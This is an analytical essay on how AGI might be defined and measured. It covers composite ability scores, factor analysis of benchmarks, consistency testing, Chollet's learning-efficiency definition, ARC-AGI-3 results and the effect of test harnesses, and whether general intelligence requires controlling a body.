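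To support the new measure, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because a model's score on a benchmark depends on how hard the designers made it, and an easier set of puzzles would have supported the higher figure.

A more serious problem is that the strict averages depend on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning with an ordinary average of the subdivisions, but only 19% with Fourati's weighted geometric mean, because it scores zero for adaptation. Fourati concludes that even 24% is too generous. One could equally conclude that the method is too harsh, since almost everybody would score zero on something if the list were long enough. A person with profound amnesia would get a geometric mean of about zero on the original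 ten abilities. Few people would say that she had no general intelligence, but she would be unable to do most jobs. How much one ability can make up for another therefore depends partly on whether the score is meant to describe a mind or to predict what a system can be used for.

The choice of average doesn't affect which systems count as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* requires a score of 100%, which a system can get only with full marks for every ability, and in that case all the averages agree. The dispute is about how close other systems are to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of Fourati's point when they say that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of "amnesia". They recommend publishing all ten scores with the total, which is probably the best solution because readers can then work out any average they like.

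### A profile with no total

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind dropped the total score. Their list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. They recommend measuring speed for every faculty, but leave it off the list because it depends partly on hardware.

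The system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education do the same tasks. For each faculty, the researchers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms, and they plot the percentages as a profile. Each task tests a particular ability, and the tasks vary in format and difficulty. The researchers keep the tasks private because a model trained on the questions could answer from memory.

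The framework describes three hypothetical profiles. A system that falls below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. One that is above the median on all ten will probably do well in many situations. One that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although this would need further checking because no sample includes the full range of human ability. The framework doesn't specify which profile would make a system an AGI.

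The second profile is much harder to achieve than being "as good as an ordinary person", which is how many readers will understand it. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. But they are related. Suppose every pair had a correlation of 0.5, which would produce a general factor of about the size psychologists find in people. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven would then meet the standard, although it sounds as though half should.

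Nobody can yet draw up a complete profile, because some faculties lack good tests. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they announced the framework in March 2026, they added executive functions to the list and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five faculties, half of those in the framework. They also say researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects a system's performance on practical tasks. Psychologists have this kind of evidence for people, since g predicts school results and job performance fairly well.

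The two frameworks can also disagree about what counts as having an ability. Suppose an assistant remembers nothing from one day to the next, but keeps written notes and reads them before each conversation. Burnell and colleagues would give it credit for memory, because they consider how well a system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. Hendrycks and colleagues regard looking things up in stored documents as a way of hiding a weakness, and doubt that it can replace a memory that takes in experience continually. Yet their own sample questions, such as what a user talked about yesterday, would not distinguish notes from such a memory unless the examiner took the notes away. Their objection is stronger for work that builds up over weeks, where the notes might become too long or omit something that matters later.

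### Do tests designed for people work on machines?

An IQ test can be fairly short because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Krakauer investigated whether this is also true of language models, treating the models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. The data covered 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, though many scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in these models' scores, far more than the 40–60% in people.

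Part of this is because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%, which is still high. Krakauer also compared models released at about the same time. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes this "fall of G" to companies beginning to specialise after they had all been building larger versions of the same design. After September 2024, a second factor seemed to separate models that reason at length from those that rely on recall, but there were only four models, too few for a statistical test.

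The fall may not be real, because seven models is a tiny sample. The best models were also approaching the maximum score on several of these benchmarks, which leaves little variation to analyse. Krakauer also argues that strengths trade off against one another, because most of the correlations between benchmarks turn negative once the general factor is removed. Much of this effect is arithmetic. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below it on another. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The more interesting result is that competition mathematics still pairs with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

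Even a strong general factor would not mean the same in models as in people. Krakauer points out that models are not a random sample, since engineers design each one to improve on the last. Companies also train them on much the same text and know which benchmarks they will face. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor of 66% across 591 models. Krakauer reports their view that it reflects achievement more than intelligence, much as an exam result reflects what a pupil has learnt. *A Definition of AGI* reports that Ilić and Gignac's work and another study found models' abilities to be closely related to the amount of computing used to train them. The factor may therefore largely reflect how much companies spent on training.

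A more basic limitation is that factor analysis uses only the differences between test-takers, so it cannot detect weaknesses they all share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model did, that weakness would not affect the correlations, and researchers could still find a general factor of 90% among models that could not store long-term memories.

Such weaknesses do seem to exist. *CogGym* (2026) tested models on published experiments on human thinking and compared their judgments with those of the original participants. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people in the same experiments and differ from them in the same experiments. Both agreed with people far less than people agree with one another, partly because the models' judgments were too confident and varied too little. A judgment that differs from the typical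 human one isn't always wrong, so this is better evidence that models think differently than that they think badly. But it makes it riskier to assume that a test measures the same ability in a model as in a person.

Vision provides a clearer example. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six models 85 problems that people find easy, such as counting the faces or the tangled loops in a picture. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, solving nine. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved three, although it is among the strongest models at reasoning and programming. Three people averaged 96%. That is a small sample, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. A psychologist would not think to check whether someone who could program at a professional level could also count loops. *A Definition of AGI* gives scanning a picture one point out of a hundred.

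### Right once or right every time

Models also differ from people in how unpredictable their mistakes are. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity’s First Exam* with 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They began with questions that anyone could answer without special knowledge, that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and on which a mistake would look absurd in a system known for difficult work.

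The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently right answers across repeated tries and all the variants, those models' scores fell to between about 81% and 92%, with an average of 86%. The same five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they evidently had the necessary abilities but did not always use them. For the least reliable of the 18 models, the gap between the two standards was 80 percentage points.

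Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text, which suggests that the models often misread the picture.

Since the researchers chose questions that a model had already got wrong, the results probably exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks. People make careless mistakes too, and a fair comparison would also require them to be right every time. Still, the exam exposes a gap in the other two frameworks. Burnell and colleagues treat variation between tries as uncertainty about a system's true score, while Kelly and colleagues, who include Burnell, treat it as a shortcoming in its own right. The second approach is more informative for anyone who wants to leave a system to work alone. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task without an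 error only about 54% of the time, unless it can catch its own mistakes.

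## Should the test be how well a system learns something new?

The tests described so far mostly score what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that they should instead measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He defined intelligence as this efficiency and considered skills only its product. He pointed out that developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learnt the game, so her skill is evidence that she could learn other things, but a chess program may be able to do nothing else.

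### Chollet's definition

Chollet's full formula averages over every course of practice that leads to success. Without that detail, each task contributes the following amount, and a system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

- Value is how much the task matters. To measure humanlike intelligence, one would give weight only to tasks that matter to people.
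- Skill is how well the system copes with new situations once practice is over, such as unseen levels of a video game.
- Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is zero if the simplest method that worked in practice also works in the test, and higher the more that method has to change.
- Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system has before it starts. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task hardly counts.
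- Experience is the relevant new information that the system meets in practice. If a fast learner has absorbed everything after 10 examples, further repetition costs it nothing. A slow learner that needs 100 examples pays for all of them.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game. Both start with prior knowledge of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.8. The generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and the value is 1. System A needs experience of 0.3 and system B needs 0.7.

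- System A: 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.0
- System B: 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5

A and B would tie in a tournament, but by Chollet's definition A is twice as intelligent, at least at this game. Programming some of the strategy into B would not close the gap, because that would only replace experience with prior knowledge.

Chollet defines difficulty, prior knowledge and experience by the length of the shortest possible computer program for a solution. No general method can find that length, so nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system. He offers the formula as a guide to designing tests and does not call it the "one true" definition.

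The obvious objection is that people also call someone intelligent for what she knows and can do. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chen and colleagues give the example of a chess master who plays no worse for having taken ten years to learn. Chollet partly answers the objection by agreeing that performance is the right measure when people only want a particular task done. Efficiency matters more for tasks that the system's makers did not foresee, and an AGI would face many of those.

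### Games without instructions

Chollet's paper included a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025.

Developers found ways to prepare for both. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, that scored about 76% on one public set but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation also noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' own number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) without being told it, which suggests that its training data contained a lot of ARC material.

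The ARC Prize Foundation therefore switched to games. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, and the foundation keeps 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only ideas that psychologists think people have from infancy, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

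To score each level, the foundation divides a human player's number of moves by the AI's and squares the result. If the person took 10 moves, an AI that took 20 gets 25% and one that took 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more because they combine the rules of earlier ones. An AI can get slightly more than 100% on a level, but not overall. The foundation counts only moves in the game, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, however long it takes.

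A score of 100% is a higher standard than matching the average person. The foundation says people can solve all the games, but it included a game if at least two of ten members of the public finished it. The human baseline for each level is also roughly the median among people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

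In March 2026 the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 had raised the record to 30.2% by the end of July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% in November, the first perfect score, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

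### Why one model has two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. With ARC Prize's "provider adapter", it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a score can depend on the test's setup. It reports that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. In long games it lost the oldest moves as well. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

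GPT-6 Astra's scores depended more on the memory settings than on the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning effort setting, including none. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is a little unfair, but the article has a point, because some harnesses contain the answer or much of it. Researchers at Duke University supplied some of the intelligence themselves when they wrote a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, though on yet another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The adapter, by contrast, contains no strategy for the games, and OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products. Chollet accepts this distinction. According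 to The Decoder, he thinks harnesses made for the benchmark are off limits, but general settings open to every customer are fair.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, so the score would apply to the model and its harness together. One reason they give is that companies often do not disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. The human brain also has specialised parts, and people do not judge someone's intelligence by testing each part separately.

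Their rule that people and machines should have the same tools probably makes 99.9% the better figure for comparing Astra with people. The human players could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, and would have done much worse if they had forgotten it every time. The same rule counts against another harness that ARC Prize tried, in which Astra could write and run its own programs, because the human players had no computer to program. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies, so Astra's 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

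With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more moves than people even when it won. Astra was less efficient than people on cost, though. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas a human attempt cost about $13.

It is also unclear which ability the games measure. People see a coloured picture, while the models receive a grid of numbers as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results depend more on perception than on planning. *ARC-AGI-3* had rejected this explanation because Opus 4.6 could play well in the same format when it had a good enough strategy. But the Duke result shows only that the format was no obstacle in that one game. If perception is the main difficulty, some of the rise since March may come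 from models getting better at reading grids.

### Is a perfect score proof of AGI?

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not call Astra an AGI. It says it made clear at the games' launch that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

The foundation's record mostly counters the suspicion that it has moved the threshold as AI has passed one test after another. Chollet wrote in 2019 that skill at a task cannot demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself about learning a broad range of skills. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1, he wrote that passing it was not the same as AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* called the gap between current AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target" when every model was scoring below 1%.

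The caution is also reasonable in itself. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, but a system that solves them isn't necessarily an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and a narrow system may do well at them too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate competition with 72.56%, using a program that runs offline. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard harness, although on a different set of private games, and a program built for the competition can presumably do little else.

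The critics are right about how the foundation used low scores. ARC Prize put the slogan "AGI remains unsolved" on its website above a notice that its Grand Prize was unclaimed, and *ARC-AGI-3* cited models' limited ability to handle new domains as a key argument that they fell short of AGI. High scores must therefore be some evidence for AGI. To its credit, ARC Prize does say that Astra is meaningful progress.

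ARC Prize is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation and for AI that improves itself, which may be harder to defend. All three versions of ARC used problems that ordinary people could solve without training, but most people cannot make an original discovery or build a better AI. If ARC Prize made either of these a condition for AGI, it would move the threshold from what an ordinary person can do to what an exceptional person can do. It doesn't need to, because strong models still get some problems wrong that people find easy, including the picture puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers*.

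### Could it discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that uses an exceptional person as the standard. Developers would train a model only on what people knew by 1911, then see whether it arrived at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen. By 1911 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces that Einstein would use, but nobody had yet published the theory itself. In Chollet's terms, the examiners would know the model's prior knowledge, and the generalisation difficulty would be enormous.

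The test also requires a system to work out what sort of theory to look for, as Einstein had to. Most of AI's successes in mathematics have not required this. For example, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, but mathematicians had already stated exactly what needed proving.

However, almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed this test, so Chen and colleagues' objection to requiring revolutionary discoveries surely applies here. Hassabis could reply that Einstein had a human brain, so a machine that matches everything human brains can do must match his. That standard is consistent but far above the level of a typical adult, or even a typical physicist. Passing would be very strong evidence of general intelligence, but we would learn little from a failure about whether a system had reached the ordinary human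 level.

A model might also fail simply because it is weak, since far less text survives from before 1912 than companies use to train a modern model. A pass would need checking too, because a single modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer.

### Learning that lasts, and learning from less

People can usually still play a game days after learning it. But companies normally fix a model's internal numbers before releasing it, so whatever it works out during a game is lost unless the software saves it. Burnell and colleagues think a robust system should be able to keep learning and retain what it learns. Some models were far from this in 2025, when GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

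ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for lasting learning, and Chollet's formula doesn't require it. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes a system begins each task with only its built-in knowledge, but he says the formula could be extended to cover learning over a lifetime.

A defender of current systems can reply that a model's saved notes count as memory, as they would for Burnell and colleagues. This is persuasive for facts and rules, but less so for skills that are hard to put into words. Astra's scores are also a reason for doubt. It scored 62.7% with only the notes it chose to keep, so it evidently left out a good deal that it needed, even within a single game.

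The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach has raised a different problem with models, the amount of data they need. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, whereas a child hears perhaps 100 million words by her early teens. The model's training data was roughly 100,000 times larger, which looks like a serious failing if intelligence is efficient learning.

Chollet's paper gives a reason to doubt the common answer that evolution had already done much of the child's learning. Genes can carry only a limited amount of information, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time, so children cannot inherit much detailed knowledge. A better answer separates the data needed to build a model from the data the model needs to learn its next task. Astra's training presumably took an enormous amount of data, but once trained it usually worked out a new game in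 fewer moves than people did.

Whether that makes Astra an efficient learner depends on what it was trained on. Chollet's formula counts only task-relevant knowledge against a system, so training on trillions of words about history and cooking would barely lower Astra's efficiency rating on a puzzle game. Practice on thousands of similar games would lower it a lot, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data to find out whether Astra had any.

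## Does AGI need to control a body?

In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, who studies machine learning at New York University, said that current AI systems beat most people on most problems "that can be solved on paper". Yann LeCun, a professor at the same university and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that no robot can do housework as well as a ten-year-old, or even match a house cat.

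Both could be right, since Wilson was talking about written problems and LeCun about physical ones. Someone who agrees with both still has to decide whether a system that solves written problems but fails at housework is an AGI. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports that LeCun's team at Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence" to "AGI", because he thinks human intelligence is too specialised to be called "general". Housework is still the usual example for people who think AGI requires robotic control.

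The cat is an odder choice. Cats can jump onto a narrow shelf without knocking anything off, and nobody thinks they have general intelligence, so physical skill can't be sufficient for it. People who think it is necessary may have any of four claims in mind:

- Intelligence cannot exist without a body.
- Intelligence could exist without a body, but a system cannot acquire it without one.
- Controlling a body is one of the things human minds do, so it belongs on any list of human abilities.
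- Most work is partly physical, so a system with no body cannot replace most workers.

### Can intelligence exist without a body?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the classic case for bodies in "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990). Most AI programs of the time manipulated symbols, such as one for "chair", and only the programmer knew what the symbols stood for. Brooks argued that an intelligent system has to connect its internal states to the world through its own sensors and motors. He built small robots on this principle. One layer of the control system avoided obstacles, a second made the robot wander and a third sent it towards distant places. The robots had no central map, because they could always sense their surroundings again.

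Brooks also argued from evolution in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). He noted that life took more than three billion years to get from single cells to mammals, whereas people acquired expert knowledge only within the last few hundred years. He inferred that sensing and moving were the hard part, and that language and reasoning would be fairly simple for a creature that could already do both.

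Engineers have since built systems that can't move but use language fluently and can do a great deal of expert reasoning. Brooks's defenders can reply, correctly, that these systems learnt from text written by people with bodies. But this implies that a system can get much of the benefit of having a body second-hand.

Paralysis is the standard counterexample to the idea that general intelligence requires control of a body. After a stroke left the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralyzed, he dictated a memoir by blinking one eye. Chen and colleagues use Stephen Hawking as their example. Johnson also cites their comparison with the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. People can't do this, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. The octopus comparison supports Chen and colleagues' argument less well than the Hawking example does, because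 most definitions of AGI compare machines with people, and ordinary people can do physical tasks such as making a bed.

Bauby and Hawking prove that someone can be highly intelligent while controlling almost none of their body, and control is what the robotic-control criterion requires. Both could still see and hear, so their cases don't prove that a mind could do without a body altogether.

### Can intelligence develop without a body?

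Neither man's case helps much with this question, because both had already learnt about the world in the usual way. Hawking could walk and play normally as a child, and Bauby was in his forties when he had his stroke.

Held and Hein's experiment with kittens (1963) is better evidence. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for daily sessions in which one kitten walked around, pulling the other in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. Only the walking kittens learnt to judge depth by sight during these sessions, though the passengers soon caught up once they could move about freely. To learn this, the kittens apparently needed their own movements to change what they saw. *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, gives a human example, in which a child learns about objects by pushing one to see whether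 it falls.

LeCun argues from the amount of data that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. As IBM reports his argument, a four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours but has taken in as much data through the eyes as the biggest language models get from text. The comparison is plausible. LLaMa-3.1-405B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 trillion bytes. To take in that much in 16,000 hours (57.6 million seconds), a child's eyes would have to deliver about a million bytes a second, and physiologists' estimates for the optic nerve are of that order.

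Bach's comparison favoured the child because it counted only words, whereas LeCun counts everything the child sees. But most of what a child sees is repetitive. A bedroom wall, for example, looks much the same from one second to the next.

Blind children are a more serious problem for the argument. LeCun says that they get their data through touch, but touch carries far less data than sight, and blindness does not prevent a child from growing up with normal intelligence. The quantity of sensory data therefore can't be what matters most. Children who can barely move are a similar problem for the view that development depends on movement. Von Gontard and colleagues (2002) tested children and teenagers with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, often from infancy, and found that their intelligence was in the normal range. Many people with the disease never walk,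 but they can still look around, handle light things and ask others to move heavy ones. The study therefore shows that intelligence doesn't require normal movement, though it may still require acting on the world in some way.

A system may be able to act without a body. GPT-6 Astra learnt the ARC-AGI-3 games by pressing keys, much as a child learns by pushing a cup off a table. LeCun's conclusion also concerns training on text alone, and companies now train their leading models on images too. He could still be right that such models will never learn how objects behave as well as a ten-year-old has. But that would be a prediction about one training method, and would not show that AGI needs a body by definition.

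### Is controlling a body a mental ability?

In "Mind Children" (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that people sense and move without noticing because these abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought has had very little time to evolve and still takes effort. People then mistake that effort for a sign that abstract thought is inherently difficult.

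Moravec's paradox is a good reason to distrust any test made up only of things people find hard. Wilson's phrase "on paper" selects such problems almost by definition. However, Moravec was describing which abilities are hard to build, not whether an AGI must have all of them.

Zador and colleagues (2023), a group of neuroscientists and AI researchers that included LeCun, turned the point into a research programme. Their "embodied Turing test" would require an artificial animal to deal with the physical world as well as a real animal does. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. They expected a machine with these evolutionarily older abilities to be much easier to develop into one with human abilities. A perfect artificial squirrel would not be an AGI, so the test is better understood as a route to AGI than as a definition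 of it. This may be why Yoshua Bengio could co-author both that proposal and *A Definition of AGI*, which leaves out physical skill.

That paper set out to test the mind and not the machinery attached to it, but much of a motor skill is in the mind, or at least the brain. In 2012 Hochberg and colleagues reported that a woman who had been unable to use her arms for almost 15 years drank coffee from a bottle by controlling a robot arm through an implant in her brain. She had kept the ability to direct an arm. A supporter of the robotic-control criterion can therefore agree that paralysed people are intelligent and still count a machine's lack of physical skill against it, since many AI systems fail at simple chores even when given a working robot.

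*A Definition of AGI* doesn't keep to its own rule either, because it awards marks for reaction time and for moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. The CHC theory behind it also has categories for physical coordination and touch. Ordinary usage would have been a better reason to leave those categories out. People don't consider a mathematician less intelligent because she is clumsy, and standard IQ tests don't test whether someone can catch a ball.

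Burnell and colleagues include motor control in their framework, but the framework is further from LeCun's view than this suggests. They define motor control as the ability to control "a body or robotic actuators", and they separate carrying out an action well from deciding which action to take. It is one of three kinds of action, along with computer control and tool use, and action is one of four parts of the faculty they call generation. If every part had equal weight, motor control would make up a twelfth of one faculty out of ten. A system that had never moved anything could still beat the median person on generation through its writing, speech and computer use. The framework doesn't set the weights, so a tester who cared about housework could make motor control count for more. Burnell and colleagues also leave out the details of touch, smell and the sense of temperature, though they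 acknowledge that all three could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking.

### Physical work

The claim about work is the easiest to defend, because nurses, cooks, electricians and cleaners all have to move things, but it is the least relevant to whether a system is intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told TRT World in 2024 that the best AI systems were already "general" but struggled with long tasks and with "tasks that require physical actions", which kept them from fully replacing human labour. He expected cheap remote AI workers to come first, and most human labour to become obsolete once they later had robots to operate.

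Bostrom could consistently say both things because he treated generality and the ability to replace workers as different properties. People who define AGI by the work it can do have to decide whether physical jobs count, while those who define it by thinking can call a disembodied system an AGI even though it would leave most plumbers employed.

### Weak mind or weak hardware?

Suppose a robot drops a plate while loading a dishwasher. The AI may have chosen the wrong movement, or the robot's fingers may be too clumsy for anybody to do better. Engineers can test this by giving remote control of the same robot to a person who sees only through its cameras. If she loads the dishwasher, the hardware was good enough and the problem is the AI. If she fails too, the hardware may be inadequate, or she may need more practice with the controls.

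People passed this test with household robots long before AI did. In 2008, a person could tidy a living room by remotely controlling a Stanford robot called PR1. The robot's arms were good enough, but no program of the time could use them to do the same. LeCun's comparison with a ten-year-old would be fairest if the child were controlling the robot.

Some benchmarks now compare an AI with people controlling the same robot. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in a simulated house with 100 activities that range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. People first completed each activity 200 times by controlling the simulated robot remotely, which produced about 1,950 hours of recordings. The AI then has to do the activity with the same body in at most one and a half times the average human time, and it gets partial credit for each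 goal it meets. The winning entry in the 2025 contest, which had 50 activities and allowed twice the human time, scored about 26%. People had completed all 50 with that robot, so the limits of its body don't explain the low score.

The test can also use a person's body in place of the robot's. An AI could watch through a camera and tell someone what to do, and that person would do only what it said. A paralysed man can make coffee this way by directing a carer. If an AI can too, it understands kitchens well enough and lacks only motor control. An AI whose instructions make no sense would still fail with a better robot.

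### The coffee test, the Tong Test and the model car

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested the best-known physical test, in which a machine must go into an ordinary house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee maker, the coffee, a mug and water, and work out which buttons to press. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the coffee test among many proposals and says that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

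The coffee test is appealing because it requires a range of abilities, including vision, common sense and a steady hand, and most adults would pass. But because the test is well known, a company could train a robot for it on thousands of kitchens. The robot might then make coffee very well but be unable to make tea, much as a chess computer can only play chess. The test would be much better if the examiner chose the drink or chore after the robot arrived.

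The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence tried to solve this problem with the Tong Test, named after the Chinese word for "general" and described by Peng, Han and colleagues (2023) in the journal Engineering. The system controls a character in a simulated world with objects and other characters. There is no fixed list of tasks, and the examiners can generate any number of situations. They grade the system's abilities and values on a five-level scale. An AGI should also set its own tasks. In 2024 the institute demonstrated a virtual child, Tong Tong, who wiped up spilt milk and straightened a crooked picture without instructions.

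A virtual body avoids the problem of weak hardware, but it also makes the task somewhat easier, since simulated milk is more predictable than real milk. The other drawback is that the Tong Test combines physical skill, social understanding and values, so a bad result wouldn't show whether a system was unable to clean up the milk or had no motive to.

The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about when general AI will arrive, and only one requires a robot. According to The Decoder, a "weakly general" system must, among other things, solve the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria for the full version. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile, expert-style questioning, do well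 on sets of academic and programming questions, and assemble a detailed model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car from the instructions. The rules allow it "appropriate actuators", so a failure can't be blamed on bad hardware, and a single success is enough.

| | Median forecast, October 2025 | Median forecast, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, no robot | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 |
| General AI, including the model car | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 |
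| Gap | about 5 years 8 months | about 3 years 2 months |

The 2025 dates are from the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). Over the following months, forecasters moved the first date forward by about six weeks and the second by more than two and a half years. Robotics accounts for only part of the gap between the two dates, because the full version also has a much harder Turing test. The forecasters are also very unsure, and their range for the full version ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

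### What robots could do in homes by late 2026

Physical Intelligence, which makes AI models for robots, said in its announcement *π0.5* (2025) that the main difficulty was now getting robots to do even simple tasks in new places or with new objects. Agility was no longer the main problem, since robots could already dance and fold laundry. Because every home is different, the most informative results come from homes the robot has not seen in training.

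| System | Setting | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's Memo, July 2026 | unfamiliar homes | folding laundry | 99.1% |
| Figure's humanoid with Helix 2.5, September 2026 | 30 unfamiliar homes | tidying a living room, folding towels, making beds | 56% |
| Gemma, November 2026 | ten further simulated homes | household help and safety | 42% |

Memo, made by the company Sunday, is a robot on wheels with two arms. It learnt basic skills from people who wore gloves fitted with sensors, then improved by practising in Sunday's offices. Sunday made its folding test harder by leaving clothes inside out, in piles or on the floor. According to humanoid.guide, Memo folded 778 of 785 items, which is probably as reliable as most ten-year-olds. Its lowest score was for blouses, at 18 out of 19.

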